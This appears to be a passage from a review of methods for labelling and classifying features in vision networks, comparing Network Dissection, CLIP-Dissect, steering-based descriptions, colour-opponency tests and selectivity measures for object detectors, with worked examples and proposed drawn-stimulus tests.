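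This happens because Broden has categories for colours and textures but none for lines, curves, corners or boundaries, so even a perfect curve detector has no correct label available. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. But the cut-off is low enough that such a unit can still get a wrong label, which does more harm than leaving it unlabelled. Suppose that a curve detector's mask covers 5,000 pixels of the invented dataset, and that 600 of them lie on car wheels, which cover 8,000 pixels in total. The score for "wheel" is 600 / 12,400, or 0.048. That is above the cut-off, so the unit is labelled a wheel detector even though 88% of its mask lies outside wheels.

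The whisker unit differs slightly because "cat" is at least related to whiskers. But the researchers who built Broden merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" or "top", so even a label for whiskers would not have specified their direction.

The crowd workers' votes fit the objection, because the automatic labels did worst in the first layer. Bau and colleagues also attribute this to Broden, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. Missing labels less obviously explain the results for texture units in the fifth layer, because Broden has 47 textures. Either that is too few, or the matching itself goes wrong, as it did with the black unit.

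A stricter cut-off would remove many of the weak matches, but it would leave those units without a label rather than give them the right one. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This supports using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't make any particular unit's label more reliable. The class "object" is especially doubtful in early layers.

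### Words instead of pixel labels

Adding curves and whiskers to Broden would mean outlining them by hand in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* avoids this by using CLIP, which turns both pictures and words into vectors and so gives a measure of how well any word fits any picture. The method computes this fit for 20,000 common English words and every picture in a collection. It also records the neuron's average activation on each picture, then picks the word $t$ with the highest score:

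$$\mathrm{sim}(t, k) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(t \mid B_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

$B_k$ is the set of pictures that activate neuron $k$ most, where pictures near the cutoff count partially. The first term is high if the word fits those pictures. The second term lowers the score of words that fit pictures in general, and $\lambda$ controls the size of this penalty.

The output is a word without a class. To test the words, the researchers used the final layer of a scene classifier, where each neuron stands for a known scene. With Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these neurons exactly right and Network Dissection 44%. The comparison is fair, but it covers only scene neurons, not those for lines or textures. The researchers also judged the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

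The larger vocabulary doesn't fully answer the objection. According to the paper, the method sometimes gives a higher-level concept than the one the neuron detects, which is the error the InceptionV1 researchers complained about. One likely reason is that CLIP compares words with whole pictures. Network Dissection uses the location of the neuron's response, whereas CLIP-Dissect loses it by averaging. If an early feature detects small corners in very different scenes, the word that best matches the pictures may have nothing to do with corners.

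Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, added the step from words to classes. They ran CLIP-Dissect on every layer of four vision transformers, and 1,450 different words came up as labels. Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted these words into nine categories, and the researchers adjusted the result by hand:

- colours (45 words)
- textures and materials (74)
- objects and machines (449)
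- places and buildings (270)
- natural elements and organisms (254)
- activities (154)
- abstract words (127)
- names (43)
- unknown (34)

Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects and organisms became dominant in late layers.

This scheme classifies words and puts each word in only one category. When a word fitted several, the researchers chose the category they thought most appropriate. "Orange" is listed as a colour, so a neuron for the fruit would count as a colour neuron. The scheme has no category for lines or shapes, so first-layer features of those kinds must either be labelled with a word from another category or be left unclassified.

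Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose similarity score was above their layer's average, roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer. They take the steady number as a sign that the labels are equally reliable in every layer, but a cut-off at the layer's own average would leave a similar number even in a layer where all the labels were poor. They did not run their own study to check the labels with people. They relied on the user study of CLIP-Dissect, in which, by their account, 55–80% of descriptions fitted and 20–30% of neurons had no simple label.

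### Descriptions from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images and produces text, so it can describe a feature without a fixed vocabulary. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) used one, Gemma 3, to compare DINOv2's registers, the extra vectors that belong to no patch, with its patch vectors that have abnormally large values. These large-valued vectors tend to appear in dull parts of the background in versions of DINOv2 without registers. The researchers trained separate SAEs on the two kinds of vector, collected nine top patches for each feature and had Gemma 3 write captions for them.

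They also arranged the features on a two-dimensional map, with similar features close together. Judging by the captions, the register features clustered around high-level concepts, while the features of the large-valued patches clustered around backgrounds and textures. To test whether this was specific to Gemma 3, they translated DINOv2's activations into CLIP's vector space and found much the same organisation.

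This evidence is weaker than it may appear, partly because Gemma 3's image encoder, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text, so the two may share biases. The paper reports no human ratings and no count of features in each class, and it uses "semantic" and "texture" to contrast groups on a map. It also doesn't explain which patches represent a register. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are partly qualitative and list a numerical texture-versus-object score as future work.

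The study also removed features and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. Removing the five most active register features reduced similarity to the original by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the large-valued patches. Removing the five least active register features reduced it by nearly as much, 47%, so the result reflects how much the model depends on its registers and is not evidence for the captions.

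In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (March 2026), Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues obtained descriptions of features without showing any top images. They gave a vision-language model a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to the vectors at all positions inside its image encoder, and asked the model to describe the highlighted element. Because the picture is empty, the description should come from the feature.

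Their main finding about classes concerns backgrounds. It comes from the 300 features whose steered descriptions and usual descriptions from top images differed most in how well they fitted the active regions. Steering often gave an accurate description of the background, such as a tangle of thin branches, where the description from top images was "bird perched on a branch". The researchers had Gemma 3 sort the descriptions into background, animal or other. For InternVL3, 41.7% changed from background to animal when the top images had heatmaps on them, but only 6.3% did when black-out masks hid the inactive patches instead. These features are an extreme selection, so the rates don't apply to features in general. They do show that an automatic labeller can confuse "background" with "object" because of how the images are displayed, as a person might.

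Steering has its own problems. The largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight when given the blank picture with no feature added, so a feature with little effect could be mistaken for a bird feature. Adding the direction at every position at once also removes the dependence on location that defines a positional feature.

Ferrando and colleagues report no human ratings. One of their automatic tests generated new images from each description and measured how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did, where guessing gives 50%. In a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, steering alone scored 67.5%, top images with heatmaps scored 79.1%, and both together scored 83.8%. On a sample of 1,000 features, random directions scored only 44%, so the descriptions do depend on the feature. But a description can score well if its images activate the feature, even if it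 gives the wrong class. For example, "bird on a branch" can score well for a branch feature if branches and birds usually appear together.

### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, returned to Network Dissection's idea of comparing features with labels that people have already made, and added a test of whether the match is more than a coincidence. They used 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour or pattern of the belly, and the 80 object types in a dataset of everyday scenes. Their SAEs work on one vector for the whole image, so the comparison is between the images that have an attribute and the images on which a feature is active. The measure is the F1 score:

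$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ (precision) is the share of images activating the feature that also have the attribute, and $R$ (recall) is the share of images with the attribute that also activate the feature.

SAEs often split one concept among several features, so the method can match an attribute to a small group. It picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the images that feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when the group's F1 no longer improves. Suppose 20 images show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 10 of them and nowhere else, for an F1 of 0.67. Feature B is active on the other 10 and on 2 wrong images, for an F1 of 0.63. Together they cover all 20 with 2 mistakes, which raises the F1 to 0.95.

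A good match may still be accidental. A feature for rain could match "umbrella" because the two appear together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

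$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. A perfect score is 1 − (−1) = 2. For the everyday scenes, the generator only removed objects, so the maximum score is 1.

The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should, while a widely used measure of monosemanticity barely changed. The match alone was less reliable. For one common type of SAE trained on the bird images, the matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked much earlier and then dropped sharply. This may be partly because a larger set of features offers more chances for an accidental match. Even untrained SAEs matched better when they had more features, and the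 researchers subtracted this effect from their match scores.

People made the annotations, and four of the researchers inspected the edited pictures, but nobody rated the matches themselves. For the everyday scenes, the inspectors rejected 36% of the pairs that an automatic classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there.

Unlike a labeller, the method also starts with an attribute and looks for features that match it, so some features match several attributes and others match none. A match describes a feature, but assigns it a class only if the annotations have classes. Every label in the everyday scenes is an object, so every matched feature would be classed as an object. Klotz and colleagues state that concepts missing from the annotations can't be matched, and they suspect that some of the unmatched features represent low-level or background concepts. If so, counting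 the matches would overstate the share of object features and leave out many of the line, texture and background features.

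## Line, shape, colour and texture

Automatic labelling is least reliable in the early layers, where many of the features to classify are lines, shapes, colours and textures. Labels in these four classes are easier to test than others because a researcher can draw what the label describes. To test the label "curve", for example, a researcher can rotate an arc on a plain background one degree at a time, or recolour it, and check whether the activation changes as it should if the label is right.

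### Lines and curves

An edge is a border between two regions, such as dark against light, and a line is a thin strip that differs from the areas on both sides of it. The eleven-class scheme puts both under "line", along with curves, if the structure is visible within a patch. The InceptionV1 researchers kept edges and lines separate, and described about a quarter of the third layer as line detectors because these units responded more strongly to one longer line than to the pattern that suits a Gabor filter. A feature that responds to red against green but not to dark against light at the same angle fits better under "colour", since that class includes sudden changes from one colour to another.

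The most informative test for a curve detector is the radial tuning curve. The researcher draws arcs facing in every direction, records the feature's activation for each, and plots it at an angle that matches the arc's direction and a distance from the centre that matches the activation. A feature that responds equally to all arcs produces a ring, while a feature for one orientation produces a single lobe.

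Ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 do well on this test. Each has one lobe, and its activation falls off gradually as the arc turns away from the preferred direction. Together the lobes cover most of the circle. Curve detectors in the third and fourth layers have a second, weaker lobe, so they also respond a little to an arc turned by 180 degrees. Some drawn arcs activated the fifth-layer neurons as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

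Drawings are useful because the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. For one of these neurons, many of those photographs show clocks, so a labeller could reasonably write "clock" and choose "object". But the neuron also responds strongly to a drawn arc, which shares only its curve with a clock.

Other drawings show that the label has no sharp limits. The neurons respond to arcs with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges at the right angle, which are in effect arcs of infinite radius. They also respond to a sharp corner if one of its arms lies along the preferred arc, and they respond more as the corner becomes rounder.

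To see how one of the neurons responds to ordinary photographs, a member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron fires in about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Although it is one of the best-understood neurons in any vision model, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its total activation. The true share is probably higher, because many of the other images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed.

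*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* repeated the radial test on a transformer. The team made synthetic images with an arc in each patch, varying the arc's angle and curvature. They measured each feature's response to an angle as its highest activation over all patches in all images with that angle. In the second layer of the supervised ViT, each curve detector responded consistently to one angle, and together the detectors covered the full range of angles.

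This is good evidence that transformers also learn a family of oriented curve detectors. But taking the maximum over all curvatures hides whether a feature prefers tight arcs or nearly straight ones, so the plot alone can't distinguish a curve detector from a line detector. Each arc was also inside a single patch, so the test doesn't show how the features respond to arcs that cross patch boundaries.

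The team found further support by estimating which earlier features contribute to a later one. In one example, colour-contrast features fed a line detector, which fed a curve detector. A feature that detects the upper half of a curve then drew on both lines and curves. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same way.

### Corners and closed figures

The same ViT has a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners, but only at certain positions relative to the patch grid. With patches 16 pixels wide, a corner can sit at 16 × 16 = 256 different offsets from the grid. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature still responds when a corner is up to two pixels out of place horizontally and vertically. It would then respond at 5 × 5 = 25 of these offsets, or about 10%. Every patch on the labeller's page would show a corner, even though the feature would miss about 90% of corners.

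Shifting a drawn corner across the image one pixel at a time would show whether a corner feature depends on the grid. A grid-dependent feature's activation would peak once every 16 pixels, whereas a general corner detector's would stay roughly level. The result wouldn't change the feature's class, but it would change what we can conclude from that class, because a layer with many grid-dependent corner features may still fail to detect most of the corners in a picture.

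The definitions also leave the class of a corner unclear. "Line" requires a linear structure in the patch, and a corner has two. "Shape" requires a clear geometric figure, such as a circle or a rectangle, and people will disagree about whether an L is one. A workable rule could reserve "shape" for features that require the parts of a figure to be in a particular arrangement. One could test this by comparing a feature's responses to the whole figure, to each part alone, and to the same parts moved out of place. A circle feature, for example, should respond far more to the closed ring than to any arc of it.

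Many apparent shape features would probably give an intermediate result. The tiny curve, corner and circle detectors in the third layer of InceptionV1 respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes. The fourth layer has triangle detectors, but later layers often seem to use them only to detect several edges at once.

### Features that single neurons hide

The curve neurons in InceptionV1's fifth layer are tuned to arcs facing in different directions, but some directions have no neuron. Gorton tested SAE features from that layer with the same kind of drawn arcs. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing directions. The network had therefore represented those directions without a separate neuron for each.

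Gorton also used SAEs to study a second-layer neuron that the InceptionV1 researchers had been unable to classify, and found that it splits into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast, and complex Gabors. Under the eleven-class scheme, the neuron would probably be polysemantic, the Gabor features would go under "line" and the contrast features under "colour". The brightness gradients are harder to place. A smooth gradient contains no line and no sudden change, so it counts as "colour" only because that definition also includes other colour properties.

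Gorton selected these examples and does not claim to have shown a general trend systematically. In the fourth and fifth layers, the SAEs covered only part of each layer, because InceptionV1 divides these layers into branches with different filter sizes. None of the features from a later SAE, trained on all branches of the fifth layer, lay entirely within the branch studied before. The most concentrated had about 80% of its positively weighted neurons there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the branch-only SAE probably missed less about curves than about other features.

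### Colour

The colour class covers features that respond to a particular hue, to a contrast between colours, or to the absence of colour, which falls under the clause about other colour properties. No single test identifies all three kinds.

*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) introduces an index of colour selectivity and applies it to VGG-M, a network with 1,888 neurons in five convolutional layers. Colour matters to this network, whose error rate on a subset of ImageNet was 27.5% with the original pictures and 51.1% with greyscale versions.

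The index for one neuron takes three steps:

1. Collect up to 100 image crops that activate the neuron to at least 70% of its maximum.
2. Average the crops into a single picture, giving more weight to those with stronger activations.
3. Find the direction in colour space along which the pixels of this picture vary most, giving more weight to pixels on which the crops agree.

The index compares this direction, $\mathbf{v}$, with the axis $\mathbf{b}$ that represents brightness:

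$$\alpha = \frac{\theta}{90}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{v}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two in degrees, so $\alpha$ is 0 if the average picture varies only in brightness and 1 if it varies only in colour. For example, if $\mathbf{v}$ has a component of 0.6 along the brightness axis and 0.8 along a red–green axis, the angle is 53 degrees and the index is 0.59. If the crops have many different colours, their average is greyish and the neuron's index is low.

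Neurons with high scores appeared throughout VGG-M, but the shallow layers were mainly responsible for representing colour. *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2016) had earlier also found that colour selectivity decreases with depth. Both results agree with the hand-labelled counts from 2025, in which colour features are concentrated in the early layers.

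A high index doesn't always mean that "colour" is the right class. The index helped to find a fourth-layer neuron that responds to red mushrooms, and most labellers would call it an object detector. A low index is ambiguous too. The top crops of a black-and-white detector are grey, so it would score near 0, but so would an edge detector that ignores colour. Showing each detector the same photograph with and without colour would tell them apart. Removing the colour should make the black-and-white detector more active and leave the edge detector almost unchanged.

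A test for colour contrast must also show which colours suppress a unit. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, adapted their test from neuroscience, where a cell is colour-opponent if some colours excite it and others inhibit it. They showed networks 360 fully saturated hues and compared each cell's responses with its baseline response to a black image. A cell is opponent if its response rises above the baseline for some hues and falls below it for others, non-opponent if its response changes in only one direction, and unresponsive if its response never changes. They sorted cells into the same three classes for spatial opponency, using greyscale stripes of various angles and widths.

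Top-activating images can't replace this test because they show only what excites a neuron. A neuron whose top images are red and cyan might contrast the two colours, or it might respond to both without distinguishing them. Harris and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that called neurons opponent because they were selective for two opposite hues.

They also give an example in which judging by eye was wrong for all four cells they examined in a small network. In pictures of the input each cell was most sensitive to, three looked like greyscale edge filters and the fourth looked like a colour detector with a contrasting centre and surround. The test showed that the three grey-looking cells were colour-opponent. The fourth was not, because blue excited it and no hue inhibited it.

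Harris and colleagues then classified whole layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The second layer was a bottleneck with between 1 and 32 cells. A single cell in this layer was colour-opponent in nearly 100% of the networks, and the share of colour-opponent cells fell as the bottleneck widened. Networks trained to recognise house numbers, a task in which colour helps little, had much less colour opponency. The amount of colour processing in a layer therefore depends on the training task and the network's width as well as on depth.

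The test has no margin of error, so a cell counts as opponent even if it only just crosses the baseline. This may inflate the shares, but it doesn't explain why they vary with the bottleneck. Untrained networks had no opponent cells. Networks with random weights matched to the mean and variance of a trained network's weights had some, but not in the same pattern across layers.

A black-and-white detector could still be misclassified. If it is active for the black image and every saturated hue suppresses it, its response stays on one side of the baseline and it counts as non-opponent, like the blue cell. Comparing a colour photograph with its greyscale version is still the better test for such a detector.

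### Texture

A texture is a pattern that repeats over an area, while a material is what a surface is made of. They often occur together, as in a brick wall, but polished steel has almost no pattern, and a chequered pattern can appear on cloth, tiles or paper. The 2014 scheme grouped materials with textures. The 2025 definition of "texture" covers only recurring textures and patterns, so a feature for polished steel would have to go elsewhere, perhaps under "object".

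*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of Network Dissection that covers objects, their parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but has no separate category for textures. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A unit that detects chequered patterns could match only one of these categories or nothing, so the figures can't show how many texture units the layer has.

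Restyling images helps to separate texture from shape. An algorithm gives the surfaces in a photograph the texture of another picture but keeps the outlines. Using this method, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Bau and colleagues adapted the method to compare how sensitive individual units are to texture and shape.

For a single feature, the results could be summarised as

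$$t = \frac{r_{\text{texture}}}{r_{\text{texture}} + r_{\text{shape}}}$$

where $r_{\text{texture}}$ is the activation when only the texture is present, and $r_{\text{shape}}$ is the activation when only the shape is. Take an invented feature whose top images all show cats. If its activation is 8 for a teapot covered in cat fur and 2 for a cat-shaped figure covered in bricks, then $t$ is 0.8 and "texture" is a better class than "object".

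Colour can distort such a score, because restyling usually changes colours as well. A feature for orange things, for example, might respond to a teapot covered in ginger fur. Repeating the test in greyscale would check for this. The score also means little in the first layers, where a feature may depend on a single patch. A patch from the middle of a cat contains fur but no outline of a cat, so almost any feature that responds there will look sensitive to texture.

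### Stripes and fur

Stripes fit the definitions of both "line" and "texture", because a striped patch contains lines and also a repeating pattern. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes the same thing both ways. When DINOv2 recognises a typewriter keyboard, features in its first two layers represent the gaps between the keys as lines, and features in the next two represent them as textures. The order is reversed when the supervised ViT processes the lettering on a street sign, with a stripe pattern in the first layer, diagonal lines in the second and curves in the third, so a feature's depth can't be used to classify it either.

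Drawing one bar, then two, then more at the same angle and thickness would distinguish line features from texture features in most cases. A line feature should respond fully to a single bar, while a texture feature should respond weakly to one bar and more strongly as bars fill the area. Line and curve detectors in InceptionV1 may respond less to many bars than to one, because parallel lines beside the preferred line seem to inhibit them weakly. The striped patterns used to test spatial opponency can't distinguish the two types because they always contain many bars.

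The spacing of the bars matters in a transformer because a feature that works patch by patch can detect the repetition only if a single patch holds several bars. When the bars are widely spaced, each patch contains just one. The test should therefore include bars both closer together and further apart than the width of a patch.

A late-layer feature that responds to a pattern could also be an object feature. For example, the supervised ViT has a feature in its tenth layer that responds to a cat's stripes and helps the model recognise a tabby. It is a texture feature if it responds just as strongly to stripes on a mattress, but an object feature if it responds only when the stripes are on a cat, because the "object" category includes parts of animals.

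Fur raises the same difficulty. It has a recurring texture, but it is also a concrete, identifiable part of an animal. The same tabby example includes features for fur texture in the second and third layers and another for animal fur in the tenth. The wording suggests that the team saw a difference, but the written definitions don't set a boundary between texture and animal part.

Three kinds of picture would help separate the possibilities: a fur rug with no animal in sight, an animal with its fur repainted as something smooth, and a surface that only resembles fur, such as dry grass or a shaggy carpet. A feature for the visual pattern should respond to the rug and the grass. A feature for fur as a material should respond to the rug but much less to the grass. A feature for part of an animal should respond much less to either, though it may still respond to the repainted animal.

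The eleven-class scheme has no class for materials, so the feature for fur as a material could still be classified as either "texture" or "object". No stimulus can settle that choice, and the scheme would need another rule to do so.

### Red circles

A feature whose top patches all show red circles fits both "colour" and "shape". Neither definition takes precedence, and such overlaps are probably common in late layers. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell found that colour and shape are strongly entangled in deeper layers, where features represent things such as car wheels, faces, and objects surrounded by blue sky. In the Granny Smith example from the supervised ViT, features for green are active from the first layer, features for round shapes appear in the seventh, and a feature in the tenth combines the two and responds only to Granny Smith apples.

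Four drawings are enough to analyse a feature that responds to a red circle: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The table gives invented activations for four features that respond equally to the red circle.

| What the feature responds to | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circles | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
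| Red and circles, added together | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only red circles | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column is the interaction between colour and shape:

$$I = r_{\text{red circle}} - r_{\text{red square}} - r_{\text{blue circle}} + r_{\text{blue square}}$$

It is zero when colour and shape contribute independently, and positive when the feature needs both together. The first two features in the table clearly belong to "colour" and "shape". The third is active for either property, so one could give it both labels or call it polysemantic. The fourth responds to a specific combination of colour and shape, and the scheme has no class for such combinations. It would have to go under "miscellaneous", unless the combination amounts to an object such as a Granny Smith apple.

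Testing for each property separately allows a feature to have more than one label. Harris and colleagues test each cell for spatial opponency and colour opponency, and call it double-opponent if it has both. In most of their networks, the majority of colour-opponent cells were also spatially opponent. If features in larger models behave similarly, a scheme that allows only one label will often leave out part of what a colour-opponent feature detects.

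### Boundaries and rims

The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 combine changes in colour with changes in fine detail. A labeller would probably see edges in the top patches and choose "line", but the patches may also contain sudden colour changes or two different textures side by side. The definitions allow "line", "colour" or "texture", and "miscellaneous" is the most accurate choice if the feature combines them.

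A researcher could find out which cue a feature responds to by drawing borders that each contain only one. The first would separate light from dark, the second two hues of equal brightness, and the third a finely patterned area from a smooth one with the same average colour. A feature that responds to only one of these borders belongs to the corresponding class, while a feature that responds to all three detects the boundary itself. The researcher should also show each border with its two sides swapped, because a boundary detector should respond to both versions.

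A boundary feature can also depend on what lies on each side. Gorton examined a boundary neuron in the fifth layer that responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The SAE appeared to split it into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. A border between two drawn areas would probably activate the general feature more than the fur one. A labeller who saw only animals against plain backgrounds could easily give both the same description.

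Another neuron, in the sixth layer of InceptionV1, is on the border between the low-level classes and objects. It looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. In the photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers preferred to regard it as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions, and said that classifying such a neuron is a judgement call. Under the eleven classes it could be a line, a shape or an object. "Shape" fits best if a drawn ellipse activates it as strongly as a real cup does, and "object" if it responds only when the cup's sides or handle are also visible.

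## Object, semantic concept and background

Researchers can use a drawn ellipse to test whether a feature responds to a cup's rim alone or only to the whole cup, but no simple drawing isolates "dog" or "kitchen". To test the features that the eleven-class scheme labels "object", "semantic" and "background", they edit photographs, remove features from the model, or trace which parts of a picture cause a response. Object features dominate the late layers, so a small change in how that class is defined can alter the counts considerably.

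### Wholes, parts and surfaces

The "object" class includes whole objects, their parts, and what vision researchers call "stuff", meaning things with no fixed shape, such as sky or grass. A labeller therefore doesn't have to decide whether a feature covers a part or a whole.

Suppose a layer has five features, one each for dogs, dogs' noses, sky, ground and kitchens. Under the 2025 definitions, the first four are objects and the kitchen feature is probably semantic, so objects make up 80% of the layer. Under the six groups of 2014, the same features would be one object, one part, two surfaces and one scene, so objects would make up 20%.

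Putting parts and whole objects in one class can hide the balance between them. In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 scene classifier. Two layers before the last convolutional layer, its units match 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. In the last convolutional layer, they match 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Parts fall from 47% to 30% of the kinds matched, which suggests that the network moves from parts towards whole objects. With a merged class, we would see only a rise from 53 kinds to 73. Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In one of its middle layers, 19 units match whole objects and 41 match parts, but all 60 would count as objects in a merged class.

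Removing a feature can show how much of an object it represents. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suppresses one DINOv2 feature at a time in every image patch, then checks which objects a segmentation readout still finds. Without a "bed" feature, the readout still labels the pillows correctly but labels the bedspread as a table. The feature therefore seems to represent the bed as a whole, while other features identify the pillows. Suppressing a "car" feature removes all the cars in a street scene and also a van, so "car" is too narrow a description, but "object" is still the right class. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how often suppression gives such clear results.

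### Things and ideas

The "semantic" label is for features whose images share a high-level idea. It overlaps with "object", because "dog" and "nose" are also ideas. A workable rule is to choose "object" if the labeller could outline the same kind of thing in every image, and "semantic" otherwise.

A feature in the sixth layer of the supervised ViT responds to the foreheads of many different animals. By this rule it is an object feature, since a forehead is as concrete as a dog's nose. Yet *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* presents it as a sign that the network learns abstract semantic representations, because the foreheads look so different from one another. A labeller who took "semantic" to mean "general" would call it a semantic concept, while one who took it to mean "not a concrete thing" would call it an object feature.

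The same problem affects any feature for a broad category. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counts DINOv2 features that capture superordinate concepts, which are categories that contain narrower ones, as "animal" contains "dog" and "fish". Of 491,520 SAE features from all layers, 479 scored above 0.99 on its measure, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original neurons. Such features therefore exist but are rare, at about one in a thousand by this strict standard. An "animal" feature fits "object" if all animals count as the same kind of thing, and "semantic" if a fish and a dog share only an idea. The written definitions don't specify how similar things must be to count as the same kind.

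Other features are clearly semantic. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SigLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, has features that respond both to pictures of something and to writing about it, though a photograph of a thing and its printed name have no visible object in common. Han and colleagues found a CLIP feature for "three", which can't be an object feature because three cups and three dogs share only their number.

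Features for spatial relations are harder to classify. The middle layers of the supervised ViT have features for the space between two objects and for vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet. DINOv2 has features for groups of objects at different depths and for background surfaces that slope uphill. A labeller could outline the gap between two chairs, but the gap isn't an object and is only a small part of the background. "Semantic" is probably the best label, with "miscellaneous" as the alternative. The 2025 team found that such features took considerable effort to interpret, and gives this as a reason why the middle layers got lower interpretability ratings. A hurried labeller would probably mark many of them "uninterpretable", so the number of features labelled semantic may depend on how long people spend on each display.

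### Are there object detectors?

Calling a unit an "object detector" makes a stronger claim than putting it in the class "object". The 2014 study of scene networks used the term for units whose top images mostly showed one kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether such units can distinguish the object from everything else. They recorded the responses of 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

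They compared several measures of selectivity. For precision, they kept the 2014 study's score over a unit's top 60 images but used ImageNet's class labels instead of themes that people named. Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares average activations:

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation on images of class $A$, and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean on all other images. The remaining measures come from signal detection, which treats the unit as a yes-or-no test with a threshold:

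$$\text{informedness} = \text{hit rate} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The hit rate, or recall, is the share of the class's images that exceed the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images that stay below it. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that carries no information about the class. Gale and colleagues used the class and threshold that gave each unit its highest informedness.

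One unit in the sixth layer responds to Monarch butterflies. Its scores vary widely:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Hit rate with the threshold at the top 60 images | 0.05 |

This unit counts as a Monarch detector by the 2014 criterion of 75% precision, because 59 of its top 60 images show Monarchs. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarch images, so the top 60 include only 5% of them, and 72 don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. The highest share for any unit in the three layers was 8%. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

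The low hit rates support this conclusion better than the false alarms do. The paper reports that over 99% of the images that activate the butterfly unit are false alarms at the threshold with the highest informedness. (Its methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-Monarch images above the threshold, but that share can't exceed 18% when informedness is 0.82.) Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection, so even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. If the threshold let through 90% of the Monarchs and 8% of the other images, matching the unit's informedness of 0.82, about 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images would pass. False alarms would then make up 98% of the images that passed, slightly below the reported figure. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, they would make up only 8%.

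The researchers also examined units in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. For one VGG-16 unit, only 53 of the 100 most activating images showed buses, which makes it a poor detector in the strict sense. But only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses, so they were about 180 times as common among the unit's top images as in the whole set.

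Narrow class labels may also make some units look less selective than they are. People who saw synthetic images for one unit in the fifth layer of AlexNet all agreed that it responded to dogs. ImageNet has a separate class for each breed, such as flat-coated retriever, so a unit that responded equally to all dogs would get a low selectivity score for every breed. This objection doesn't apply to the Monarch results, where the class is already specific.

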